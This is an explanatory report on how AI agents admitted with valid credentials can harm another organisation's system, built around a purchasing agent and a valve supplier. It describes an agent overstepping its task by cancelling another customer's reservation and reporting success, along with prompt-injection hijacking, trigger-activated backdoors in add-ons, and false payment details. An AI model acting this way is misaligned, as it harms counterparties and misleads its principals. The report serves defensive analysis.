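# Cross-boundary contagion among AI agents: how an agent with valid credentials can harm the system that admits it

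## Agents that work in other organisations' systems

Cross-boundary contagion among AI agents occurs when an agent run by one organisation passes harmful instructions or behaviour to agents run by another. It can start with an agent that the second organisation let in after checking that its credentials were valid.

An agent here is software that is built on a large language model and works in a loop. It plans a step towards its task, carries the step out through tools (a search, an order form, a message to another program), reads the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, counts software as an agent only if it works in this loop. The report uses "planning" as shorthand for producing output that would pass for planning if a person had written it, and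 the word implies nothing about understanding or intent.

Much of the work that companies give agents takes place in the company's own systems, on its own documents and code. The problems described here begin when an agent works in another organisation's system.

### The purchasing agent and the supplier

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy valves from a supplier. The manufacturer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The manufacturer's network, where its staff configured the agent and gave it credentials, is the agent's home system. The supplier's ordering system is the receiving system, which belongs to another organisation, accepts those credentials and lets the agent act. The supplier runs three agents of its own there, one each for quotes, stock and billing.

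When the purchasing agent connects, it presents a credential, a verifiable statement about the agent. It might state that the agent works for this buyer and may order up to €50,000 of parts a month. The issuer signs the credential and vouches for the statement. Here the issuer is the buyer, though it could be an outside identity service. The supplier needs such a statement because it cannot measure for itself how far a stranger's agent represents its principal. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a design for communication between people's personal agents, gives this reason for having the agent's home side sign a credential.

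The supplier's system now has to establish who the agent is (authentication) and decide what it may do (authorisation). The buyer also makes an authorisation decision when it gives the agent a mandate, but the supplier's decision is the one that applies in its own system, and it can be narrower than the mandate. Knowing who the agent is does not settle what it should be allowed to do. In an older paper on trust between software agents, Finin and Joshi observed that the problem reduces to authentication only in a closed setting, where agents deal with familiar partners whose rights they already know. In an open setting, agents have to do business even when they can learn very little from a partner's true name.

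Suppose the supplier lets the agent read the catalogue, ask for quotes, place orders and write to the supplier's own agents. The permission to write messages probably matters most for contagion, though it looks like the mildest. The system can reject an order with an invalid field, such as a negative quantity, but a message to the quoting agent is free text. The quoting agent reads the message and acts on it, so the sender has some influence over what the supplier's software does next.

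The purchasing agent might harm the supplier by reserving stock that the buyer has no plan to pay for, so that competitors cannot get it. It might ask for a thousand slightly different quotes and work out the supplier's discount formula from the answers. It might send the billing agent false payment details. All of this is adversarial behaviour, meaning action against the receiving system's rules or interests, whether or not any person intended it. Somebody at the buyer may have told the agent to do it, or the model may have found the tactic itself as a way to get the lowest price.

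An outsider may also be steering the agent through prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads that the agent takes for an instruction. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, lists web pages, retrieved documents and tool output among the untrusted material that agents take in. A page of valve specifications that the purchasing agent read an hour earlier could contain the injected text. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of identity and authorisation among agents, calls this a confused deputy, an old term in computer security, because an agent with legitimate authority uses it towards an attacker's goal. The supplier sees the same credential in all these cases.

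### Where one organisation's controls end

If the supplier's own billing agent misbehaves, the supplier's engineers can read its instructions, logs and stored memory, replace its model or switch it off. They can do almost none of this with the buyer's purchasing agent, because they have only its credential and the requests and messages it sends. They can block it from their system but cannot correct its behaviour. They know which model it runs on only if the buyer tells them, and then they have to take the buyer's word for it.

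Each organisation keeps its own logs, identity records and monitoring, and by default these are not connected to the other organisation's. Reid and colleagues call this cross-organisational opacity. If an order placed by a buyer's agent goes wrong, the supplier has a record of what the agent asked for and the buyer has a record of why, and finding the cause may require both.

Some of the opacity is deliberate. The Agent2Agent protocol is an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other and share tasks. It is designed to let them cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools", according to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents this as a benefit because it protects private data and intellectual property. The buyer in the valve example would have good reason to insist on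 it, since the agent's instructions may well include the highest price the buyer will pay, which the buyer would especially want to keep from the supplier.

So the supplier cannot expect to get more transparency just by asking for it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on the limits of authorisation among multiple agents, points out that if the sending side hands over the evidence behind its judgement of an agent, one company's internal conversation logs end up in another company's system.

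The same problem limits testing. The supplier can test its own agents together before deploying them, but it cannot copy the buyer's agent into a test environment without the buyer's cooperation. Otherwise, it has to build a stand-in and guess how the real agent behaves. Reid and colleagues allow this as a fallback but rate it below joint testing, because the result depends heavily on those guesses.

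Mistakes are also harder to undo across organisations. If an entry in the supplier's own stock records is wrong, somebody can restore yesterday's copy. Once the supplier has confirmed an order to another company, or sent it confidential prices, it cannot undo either alone. It has to rely on the buyer's goodwill, the contract or a court, all of which are much slower than the agents, which keep working in the meantime.

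The buyer can see just as little of the supplier's agents and has its own reasons to worry about what they send back. The example covers only the supplier's side because only the supplier opens its system.

### One authority, shared rules, or neither

The severity of the blindness depends on what the two organisations have agreed beforehand. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

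Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent in the system. It trusts them because it knows where they came from, and it can change or stop any of them. The supplier's agents for quotes, stock and billing are governed this way as long as they deal only with each other.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with common rules. An agreement covers matters such as conduct, liability and disputes, and the organisations share infrastructure such as message formats and identity checks. The participants may write the rules together, as a buyer and a supplier do in a standing contract, or a marketplace operator may set them for everyone. Either way, each organisation governs only its own agents.

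Open environments have no common authority. Some participants may adopt the same voluntary standards, but nobody can make the others follow them. Reid and colleagues advise organisations in these environments to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first.

The purchasing agent belongs to the federated setting if the buyer and the supplier have a contract that covers agents. If the supplier later opens its ordering system to any agent with a credential from a recognised issuer, it moves most of the way into the open setting, even though its software might hardly change. An organisation's setting depends on whom it chooses to connect with, and it can make that choice without noticing. For example, if a company builds a customer portal for people and one customer sends an agent instead, the company has an agent it does not govern inside its system.

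Real deployments are close to the example but do not fully match it. Under federated rules, Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within limits that Walmart sets, but Reid and colleagues note that the suppliers still use human staff. They regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension of a working system. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for operators including DHL and Ryder, also mostly with people. SiriusXM's Harmony, a customer-service agent with authority over refunds, belongs to the same setting when it serves customers who have accepted the company's terms and can be relied on to follow them.

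Pactum (2026) says that more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises rely on its agents, and names AstraZeneca as a customer. The number comes from the company's own press release, so it deserves some caution. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that agents already negotiate terms and close deals while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. But PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) predicts only that buyer and supplier agents will "eventually" bargain with each other over payment dates and discounts.

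In the open setting, the agents are often personal. OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, lets people run agents that check in to flights and navigate companies' customer-service systems, with no register of acceptable counterparties. Hermes, another open-source agent, followed in March, and Microsoft Scout builds on OpenClaw's technology and adds administrative controls for companies. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, and the merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent made the transaction. Reid and colleagues count it among the open deployments even though a card network has its own rules, so the settings are not sharply separated.

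For these reasons, the full example, in which a stranger's agent talks freely to a supplier's agents, belongs more to the near future than to the present. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 mostly gave their outward-facing agents narrow tasks and strict limits, and the researchers were not yet sure what a highly autonomous agent would be useful for in that role. Consumers' agents, which don't need a risk department's approval, have already begun to use services that companies built for people, and many organisations may first encounter an outside agent this way.

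### What "contagion" covers

Contagion here begins with harmful conduct by the admitted agent and continues when that conduct, or the instruction behind it, passes to the receiving system's agents and from them to others. If the purchasing agent hoards stock and nothing else happens, the supplier just has a badly behaved customer. But the purchasing agent's message might lead the quoting agent to write a false discount rule into a shared file, and the billing agent might then apply that rule to every customer. The harm would then no longer depend on the purchasing agent, and cancelling its credential would not remove the rule.

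"Cross-boundary contagion" does not appear to have a settled definition for AI agents. The most similar phrase, "cross-boundary media contagion" in *Governance by Design* (2026), has a different meaning. That paper applies Talcott Parsons's sociology to societies of agents, and its boundaries are between the functional subsystems of a society, whereas the boundary in the example is between two firms.

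The nearest established term is cascading infection, which Reid and colleagues use for malicious instructions that spread through agents' messages and handoffs. Lee and Tiwari had called it "prompt infection" in 2024, emphasising self-replication, in which the planted text causes each agent that receives it to pass it on. This report uses "contagion" a little more broadly, because harmful behaviour can also spread without an attacker or a hidden instruction, for instance when one agent accepts another's false claim about the rules and repeats it. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, a risk description for the financial industry, describes similar risks, including compromise that spreads between agents with similar privileges or from a low-privilege agent to a more powerful one. However, a trust boundary can lie inside a single company, between an agent and its tools or between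 its memory and its next session.

Spread requires both a usable communication path and harmful adoption by the recipient, according to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which borrows its model from epidemiology. The supplier created the path when it let the purchasing agent write to the supplier's agents. It can restrict that path or make its quoting agent less likely to adopt harmful content. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that spread can also continue without a live conversation, because agents forward compromised results or store them for reuse.

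How far the harm can spread also depends on how closely the systems are connected. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) discuss this on a much larger scale. They describe the linked markets in which agents trade with one another as a "sandbox economy", and use "permeability" to mean how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They fear economic contagion, in which a crisis among trading agents sets off a crisis in the real economy, much as automated trading is thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010. A perfectly sealed sandbox would prevent this, but they consider it useless because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to be worth anything.

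The supplier faces a small version of that trade-off. If its ordering system accepts nothing from outside, it is safe from the purchasing agent but can't sell any valves. Tomašev and colleagues also call permeability a collective property that results from many people's choices and that no single actor controls. This is only partly true for the supplier. It can decide what its own ordering system accepts, but not what its carriers, its payment provider and its other customers let into theirs. If its agents exchange messages with those companies' agents, harm that its ordering system blocked can still reach it through them.

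## What a valid credential proves and what it leaves open

When the purchasing agent connects, the supplier's system checks its credential before looking at any order. Suppose the credential is valid for one hour, works only at the supplier's ordering system, and has a spending limit of €50,000 a month. Software can check all of this in well under a second, but each check establishes only a narrow fact.

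### The admission check, step by step

The supplier's system first checks the signature. The issuer keeps a private key secret and gives a matching public key to anyone who needs it. The issuer computes the signature from the credential's text and the private key, and the supplier uses the public key to test the result. If the test succeeds, somebody with the private key signed this text and nobody has changed it since. The signer may not be the issuer, because a private key can be stolen. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) recounts a case from guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA). Foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge access tokens, then got into government email accounts with them and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

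A valid signature on a credential also doesn't prove who is presenting it. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. The usual remedy is proof of possession, in which the agent signs each request with its own private key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agents, explains that this signature covers details such as the time and address of the request, so a thief who copies the token but lacks the key cannot use it.

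Next, the supplier checks whether the issuer is on the list of issuers it accepts for this purpose. A match shows that the statement comes from a party the supplier has decided to believe, but not how carefully that party checked the facts before signing. In the valve example, the buyer vouches for its own agent, so the supplier has only the buyer's signed statement, which no outsider has confirmed.

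The expiry time limits how long a stolen or outdated credential stays useful. Until the credential expires or the issuer cancels it, the supplier relies on what the issuer believed when it signed. If an agent with a one-hour credential reads a malicious web page two minutes in, the credential remains valid for the other 58 minutes.

The credential should also name its intended recipient. Otherwise a haulier that received the agent's credential for a delivery booking could present it to the supplier and order valves in the buyer's name. The supplier therefore rejects any credential addressed to somebody else. This check does not limit what the agent itself asks the supplier for.

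The scope is the list of actions that the issuer permits, and the supplier checks each request against it. This check rejects an order for €60,000 but passes one for €40,000 of valves that the buyer does not intend to pay for, because a scope covers kinds of action and amounts but not purposes. The two companies may also interpret the same scope differently. For example, permission to "manage orders" might include cancelling them at one company but not at the other. Otsuka and colleagues point out that receiving services usually lack a shared scheme for interpreting another organisation's scopes.

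Finally, an agent may be acting through a chain of delegation. The buyer's procurement manager authorises the purchasing agent, which hands the search for a special gasket to a helper agent, and the helper contacts the supplier. Each hand-over should be signed and pass on no more authority than the one before it. If the supplier can verify the whole chain, it knows whose authority the helper is using, but not whether the helper has kept to the task. In practice, the supplier can rarely verify the whole chain. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth, the main standard for delegated access, handles a single hand-over well, but no production-ready standard traces authority through several.

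The purchasing agent that read a poisoned page of valve specifications an hour earlier would pass all these steps. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that a system should decide on each action when the agent attempts it, and should consider where the content that prompted the action came from. The supplier could decide on each action as it is attempted, but it usually cannot see what the buyer's agent has read.

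### What agents carry in 2026

OAuth lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorisation server issues an access token with the permitted scopes, and the application attaches the token to its requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, has adopted OAuth. But *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers that found only 8.5% used OAuth, while 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

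Some people let agents use their personal logins. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post rather than a formal standard, called credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts because it creates gaps in accountability. If the buyer's procurement manager gave the purchasing agent her password for the supplier's portal, the supplier would see a human customer. Its logs would attribute the agent's orders to her, and it could not block the agent without blocking her too.

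NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it, and warns against long-lived tokens and broad access. It considers existing standards good enough to start with for companies' own agents. Consumers' agents are harder to handle because the receiving company has little or no control over their identity and may struggle to tell an agent from its user. Work on binding agents to their users is at an early stage.

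A workload identity belongs to a running program. SPIFFE, the leading framework, comes with software called SPIRE that inspects a process before issuing it a certificate. SPIRE can check the user account the process runs under and a digital fingerprint of its software image, so a rogue program on the same machine cannot get another program's identity just by asking for it. Otsuka and colleagues rate this the most mature option for authentication and note that the payments company Block already uses it in production with OAuth. They say its limit is that it authenticates "the container and not the content".

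The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on authentication and authorization for agents. Its draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* applies existing standards, and a working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with one under a new name. The work is still unfinished. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found only a placeholder where the draft's security considerations should have been.

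Verifiable credentials are better suited to dealings between organisations, at least in principle. An agent keeps signed statements from various issuers and shows each recipient the ones that recipient needs. The recipient can check them without a central identity provider. A statement can cover nearly anything, from who owns the agent to a test the agent once passed. The basic standards exist, and the company Indicio issues such credentials to agents, but the specifications made for agents are newer. One of them, MCP-I, went to an industry foundation only in March 2026. The Agent2Agent protocol offers something weaker, an "Agent Card" in which an operator describes its agent's skills. The operator can sign the card, but no third party confirms the contents.

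A thief can copy many of these credentials, or the keys behind them, from an ordinary computer. Hardware-bound keys prevent this, because a security chip holds the private key, signs on request and never releases it. People already use such keys as passkeys, which normally require a human gesture each time. Ganesan proposes a version that agents can operate alone. A separate program controls the keys, and a human uses a passkey to sign a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions and sets an expiry date. Among other things, the recipient checks that a counter has risen since the last use. If it hasn't, that suggests somebody has cloned the key.

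The design also grades how well the agent's machine protects the key, from level 0 for ordinary software to level 3 for a sealed environment that also isolates the agent's code. Nobody has built the full system yet. Ganesan concedes that even under the full design, an attacker who controls what the agent reads can still misuse the services that the mandate allows.

In October, NIST followed its August post with ten principles for agent identity. It acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all of them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

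### Identity, permission, code and behaviour

The supplier wants to know who the purchasing agent is, what it is authorized to do, which code it runs and how it will behave. The available credentials answer some of these questions much better than others.

| Credential | Who it is | What it may do | Which code it runs | How it will behave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth access token | The application, often with its user | Yes, as scopes | No | No |
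| Workload identity | The running program | No | Partly, through a fingerprint of the software image | No |
| Verifiable credential | If the issuer attests it | If the issuer attests it | If the issuer attests it | Past conduct or test results at most |
| Hardware-bound key in Ganesan's design | The key's holder and the human who approved it | Yes, in the mandate | At the highest protection level | No |

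*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a card that ties an agent to its developer, its code package, its operator and the setting in which it runs. Each tie has its own signature, so an attacker who takes over the operator's servers cannot substitute different code or claim a different developer. The proposal is an architecture whose performance has not yet been tested. Even if the card worked perfectly, the supplier could not infer from it how the agent will behave.

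Two copies of the purchasing agent can have the same owner, mandate and code but behave differently because only one has read the poisoned specifications. That copy sends false payment details to the billing agent, while the other just orders valves. The supplier can verify exactly the same facts about both, so those facts do not determine how an agent will behave. A narrow mandate limits the damage the hijacked copy can do, but it does not help the supplier predict which copy it will encounter.

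The same argument applies less strongly to ordinary software, because a reviewer can often work out in advance how a known program will treat a given input. A language model is harder to predict because it takes its instructions partly from whatever it reads and, as Otsuka and colleagues add, can produce different outputs from the same input.

Testing an agent before issuing its credential provides limited assurance, because the agent can change afterwards. The company that provides the language model may switch to a new version. The buyer's staff may rewrite the agent's instructions, perhaps to push harder on price. The agent may also add to its memory with every task, and a note planted there can affect what it does weeks later. The credential stays the same after such changes, even though the supplier is now dealing with a different configuration from the one that was tested.

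Some designs tie the credential to the agent's exact configuration. Otsuka and colleagues describe one that puts a fingerprint of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This detects a swapped model if the issuer has access to the parameters. A buyer that rents its model from another company usually lacks that access. The fingerprint does not detect the note planted in the agent's memory. The issuer could include the memory in the fingerprint too, but then the credential would lapse whenever the agent remembered something new.

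### Mobile agents and signed software

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that travelled from one host computer to another and carried their code and data with them. In 1996, Farmer, Guttman and Swarup proposed a security architecture for such agents. They saw that a host could not rely on authentication alone, because a hostile host earlier on the route might have made a harmless program harmful by altering its data. Their remedy was "state appraisal", in which the receiving host runs a function that examines the agent's current data and helps determine which privileges to grant the agent.

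NIST's *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999) includes attacks by agents on their hosts and on other agents among the main threats. It describes signing code as a way to confirm the code's origin and integrity, and lists it alongside other protections such as running the code in a restricted environment.

The supplier is in a worse position than those hosts. A host could examine a mobile agent's code and data because they were on its own machine, whereas the purchasing agent stays on the buyer's servers and sends messages. Even if the buyer handed over the agent's memory, much of it would be ordinary prose, and no known function can reliably predict from such text whether a model will misbehave after reading it.

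Software with a valid signature has also caused harm. In 1996 the programmer Fred McLain used a genuine certificate to sign a small web-page program that shut down visitors' computers. The signature correctly identified him as the publisher. In 2020 customers of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, installed updates that contained a back door. The updates carried the company's genuine signature because the attackers had inserted the back door before the company signed the software.

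Of the incidents Ganesan reviews, the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026 comes closest to contagion. It stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to release infected versions of the software packages they maintained. The worm needed only a valid token to publish these versions and could do so from any machine.

### How many harmful agents the check removes

A small calculation gives a feeling for how little a check of this kind may filter out. All of its figures are invented. Suppose 1,000 agents apply to the supplier and 2% of them, or 20, will act adversarially. Of these, 90% hold valid credentials, since most of them work for real companies or use stolen tokens. Of the other 980, 99% do, and the rest have expired certificates or similar faults. The check admits 18 adversarial agents and about 970 others, so the adversarial share among the admitted is

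$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.99} \approx 1.8\%.$$

Without the check, it would have been 2%. The supplier has turned away about twelve applicants, and ten of those would have done no harm.

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an applicant is adversarial by the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. If adversarial and harmless agents held credentials equally often, the ratio would be 1, and the share of adversarial agents would be the same among those admitted as among applicants, however strong the cryptography.

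The check would remove far more adversarial agents if issuers vetted conduct before they signed. Suppose they tested the agents, investigated the operators and refused anyone with a history of abuse, so that only 10% of the adversarial agents obtained credentials and 99% of the others still did. The supplier would then admit 2 adversarial agents among about 972, or 0.2%. Real issuers might struggle to get that low because, although they can refuse a known fraudster, an agent that a malicious web page later hijacks looks normal when the credential is issued.

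### What credentials are still good for

A defender of credentials can accept this arithmetic and still insist on the check, because a credential lets the supplier attribute an agent's conduct to somebody, as well as filtering applicants.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, argue that tying an agent to its principal is indispensable when the agent's action has legal consequences, as fraud or breach of contract does. A supplier can monitor everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. A bad reputation does not compensate the victim, and preventive controls never catch everything. The injured party needs a record that ties the act to the agent and a credential that ties the agent to its principal.

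Existing law already covers part of what a credential leaves open. *The Civilization Framework* cites American electronic-transactions statutes and a 2024 United Nations model law that attribute an automated agent's acts to whoever deploys it, so the buyer could not easily escape an order by blaming its software. The law seems less settled for other kinds of harm. Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate.

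Attribution can also act as a deterrent, because a company that expects to answer for its agent has a reason to supervise it and keep its keys safe. In the invented example, if deterrence kept away half of the 20 adversarial applicants, the adversarial share among the admitted agents would fall to about 0.9%, a much larger improvement than the check achieved by turning agents away.

Credentials also give the supplier an identifier to put on a blocklist, so it can bar an agent or all the agents of one buyer. Without an identifier, a barred agent could return unrecognized a minute later. It might still do so if it can easily get new credentials.

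The more often an agent has to prove its identity, the more the supplier can attribute to it. He et al. describe a range from once per session to once per message. If the purchasing agent signs only when it connects, the supplier can tie the session to the buyer but may find it hard to prove who wrote a particular message. Signing every message to the quoting agent would help settle that, which matters because free text is the most likely route for contagion. It would also make the purchasing agent's activity easier to track.

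All of this works best against principals that have something to lose. A fraudster can pay someone to act as the owner on paper, and He and colleagues concede that such a "straw principal" is a definite legal person but not the responsible party. If an outsider hijacks the agent, the buyer did not intend the harm, although possible liability still gives it a reason to guard against hijacking. A lawsuit also comes far too late to stop a false discount rule from spreading to other customers' invoices.

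Attribution can work without the supplier knowing the principal's name. He et al. describe a state-run identity system in China, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, in which one government agency knows a person's verified identity and another knows which agent belongs to the corresponding pseudonym. Business partners see neither, and a legal authority has to compel both agencies to connect the two. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that operate the system, and the paper contains no measurements from its use. He et al. acknowledge the main weakness, which is that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone.

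### Issuers the supplier has never dealt with

So far the supplier has had some reason to trust the issuer, because it knows its regular buyers and can exchange keys with them when they sign a contract. But if it opens its ordering system to strangers, an agent may present a valid credential from an identity service that nobody at the supplier has heard of. That service might be a company that investigates its customers, or a program that an attacker set up that morning.

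An attacker who runs an issuer can give all their own agents valid credentials. In the invented example, if all adversarial agents got their credentials this way, their pass rate would rise from 90% to 100%. Adversarial agents would then make up 2.02% of those admitted, very slightly more than with no check.

Zou and colleagues trace the difficulty to the lack of a shared trust anchor, an authority that both organisations already accept. Websites have one because browsers come with a list of certificate authorities. But a web certificate ties a key to a domain name, so the supplier cannot learn from it who built the agent, what code it runs or who authorised it. Companies now sell identity products for agents, but Otsuka and colleagues found that these use incompatible credential formats and different trust anchors.

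A government could provide the anchor, as in the Chinese system, or an industry could maintain a register of approved issuers. Either would save the supplier from assessing each issuer itself, but the supplier would then depend on how strictly the register's operator admits issuers and whether it removes those that sign for anyone who pays. If an issuer is listed only because it controls its own signing key, the listing doesn't show that the issuer or its agents behave well.

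Official guidance on this problem is still limited. NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), left external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's initial work and concentrated on uses inside companies, where an organisation has more control over the agents. NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses as well, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. This will probably help with some outside agents, but a consumer's agent with a well-known identity provider is an easier case than a company's agent with an unknown provider.

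The supplier could also judge an issuer by how its agents behave, but that takes many cases. It would have to admit 149 agents without an incident to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the issuer's agents act adversarially, since 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05. This assumes that the supplier notices every incident and that the agents fail independently, which is doubtful if they all run on the same model. A valve supplier may never see that many agents from one obscure issuer. Until it has better evidence, it can use the credential mainly to identify the agent. If the agent proves that it holds the same key each time, the supplier can recognise it, record its conduct and block it if necessary.

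## How an accepted agent comes to act against its host

An agent that passes the supplier's check can still do harm, and how the supplier should respond depends on the cause. If a fraudster runs the agent, closing the account mostly ends the problem. If an honest buyer's agent has read a poisoned web page, closing the account loses the supplier a customer and leaves the page online for other agents to read. In each case below, the purchasing agent has already connected and can read the catalogue, ask for quotes, place orders and write to the supplier's agents.

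### Hostile and self-interested principals

In the simplest case, the agent's principal wants to do harm. A fraudster registers a company, opens a trade account and instructs a purchasing agent to send false payment details to the supplier's billing agent. The purchasing agent works as its principal intends. A supplier checking its credential would find a genuine signature, a real company and a valid spending limit, because every statement in the credential is true. The fraudster may pay for several honest orders first.

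People committed this kind of fraud long before agents existed. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, made a similar point about attacks that use AI in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*. It said AI creates no new threats but makes existing techniques faster, more adaptable and larger in scale, which leaves defenders less time.

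Other buyers are honest but have interests that conflict with the supplier's. Suppose ten buyers each need 100 valves. Each buyer's agent reserves 100 valves at each of four suppliers, waits for the final quotes, buys from one and lets the other reservations lapse. A supplier with 300 valves accepts the first three reservations and turns the other seven buyers away. If each of those three buyers is equally likely to choose any of the four suppliers, this supplier sells 75 valves on average and gets the other 225 back when the reservations lapse. All the agents have valid credentials, and every reservation is within its agent's mandate.

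This hurts the supplier, but so does ordinary haggling, which no seller would call an attack. The supplier has to decide where hard bargaining ends and set a rule accordingly, such as requiring a deposit on large reservations. With human buyers, it could rely partly on manners. A purchasing manager might hold back because she has to phone the same salesman next week, but an agent told to get the lowest price has no such reason unless its instructions include one.

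### Agents that an outsider steers

If an outsider hijacks the agent through prompt injection, the buyer is a victim too. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* gives the example of hidden text on a web page that leads a visiting agent to reveal its user's personal data. A purchasing agent hijacked this way would still pass the supplier's check, because the hidden text changes neither the agent's key nor its mandate.

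The text can also come from a company's own systems. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's business agents. An outsider could plant text in a company's customer records, and an agent that read the records might then send data out of the company. Salesforce fixed the flaw by restricting the addresses its agents can send output to. The supplier's catalogue could have a similar problem. If customers can comment on products, one customer's comment might hijack another customer's purchasing agent, which would then harm the supplier.

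Some models resist manipulation better than others, but that resistance is not yet reliable. The identity company Okta spent several months testing agents running on OpenClaw with various models. SC Media reports that one agent refused to give the researchers an access token in a chat, but they manipulated it into exposing the token another way. Another handed over a token and only afterwards warned that someone should revoke it. These are individual episodes without success rates, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. Okta also sells identity controls, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

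### Hidden behaviour in the model or its add-ons

An attacker can also plant a harmful behaviour well before the agent connects and have it appear only under certain conditions. Suppose the buyer's staff install an add-on that converts pipe sizes. Its author has hidden a rule in it that makes the agent send false payment details once a message mentions both a particular supplier and a particular product. The agent may place hundreds of normal orders before it receives such a message.

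Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes this as a conditional policy, a rule for choosing actions that switches when a trigger is present. In simplified notation:

$$P(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} P_{\text{harmful}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ P_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The situation includes the current input, the environment (such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions), the agent's memory and the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, credentials and permissions. The probability also depends on the model's parameters. $T(s)$ equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the harmful behaviour to succeed when the trigger is present and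 the agent to look normal otherwise.

The formula covers several places where an attacker can hide the behaviour. Training can put it into the model's parameters, either at the original developer or at a company that later adapts the model. It can also sit in the agent's memory, a document store, a tool description or an add-on, in which case the model itself may be clean. Matsuoka distinguishes all of these from ordinary prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction arrives anew each time. If the purchasing agent has only read a bad page, restarting it without that page may be enough to clean it. A rule in an add-on survives the restart, and even if the message that triggered it is deleted, a later message can trigger it again.

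Testing is a weak defence against this. If the trigger occurs in one of 10,000 ordinary conversations, a tester who runs 1,000 of them will meet it with a probability of only

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%,$$

and the attacker can choose something rarer. A trigger can be a combination of everyday topics, a date, the name of a tool or something that builds up over several messages, so a tester cannot simply go through a list of suspicious words. Matsuoka adds that a test of the model in a chat window cannot certify how it behaves inside a different harness. An issuer that tested the buyer's model but not its add-ons would have missed the pipe-size converter altogether.

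The supplier's check might even be misleading. If the credential includes a fingerprint of the agent's software, and the harmful add-on was already in place when the issuer took that fingerprint, the fingerprint will match. The match proves only that nobody has changed the code, including the add-on, since then.

Experiments have produced each component of this process separately, often with high success rates. But Matsuoka found no public case, in evidence up to 5 August 2026, of the full sequence from a planted dormant rule to large-scale destruction. A single purchasing agent would need much less than that sequence to cheat one supplier, so the lack of a public case is little evidence of how likely the smaller harm is.

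### Different rules at home and at the host

Sometimes the agent follows its own company's rules in a system where different rules apply. The buyer lets its agents query internal databases as often as they like. The purchasing agent does the same at the supplier and downloads 20,000 prices in an hour to build a comparison table. The supplier's terms of use forbid bulk copying of prices, but the agent has never read the terms and the supplier's software does not enforce the ban. The agent's credential permits it to read the catalogue, so the software accepts every request.

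The supplier can tell the agent the rules when it connects, but the agent may not follow them. Developers try to make agents resistant to prompt injection by training them to distrust outside instructions, which include the supplier's rules. A well-defended purchasing agent may therefore ignore a legitimate notice such as "do not copy prices in bulk", while a more trusting one will follow both real and forged notices. The companies can avoid this problem by agreeing on the rules beforehand, so that the buyer puts them in its agent's own instructions. Without such an agreement, the supplier needs software that enforces the rules.

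### Agents that overstep their task

An agent may also overstep by pursuing its goal through means that nobody considered. The buyer asks for 200 valves by Friday, but the supplier has only 120 unreserved. The purchasing agent discovers that the ordering system lets it cancel another customer's reservation, cancels it, and reports success. Nobody wanted this, and the buyer might be horrified.

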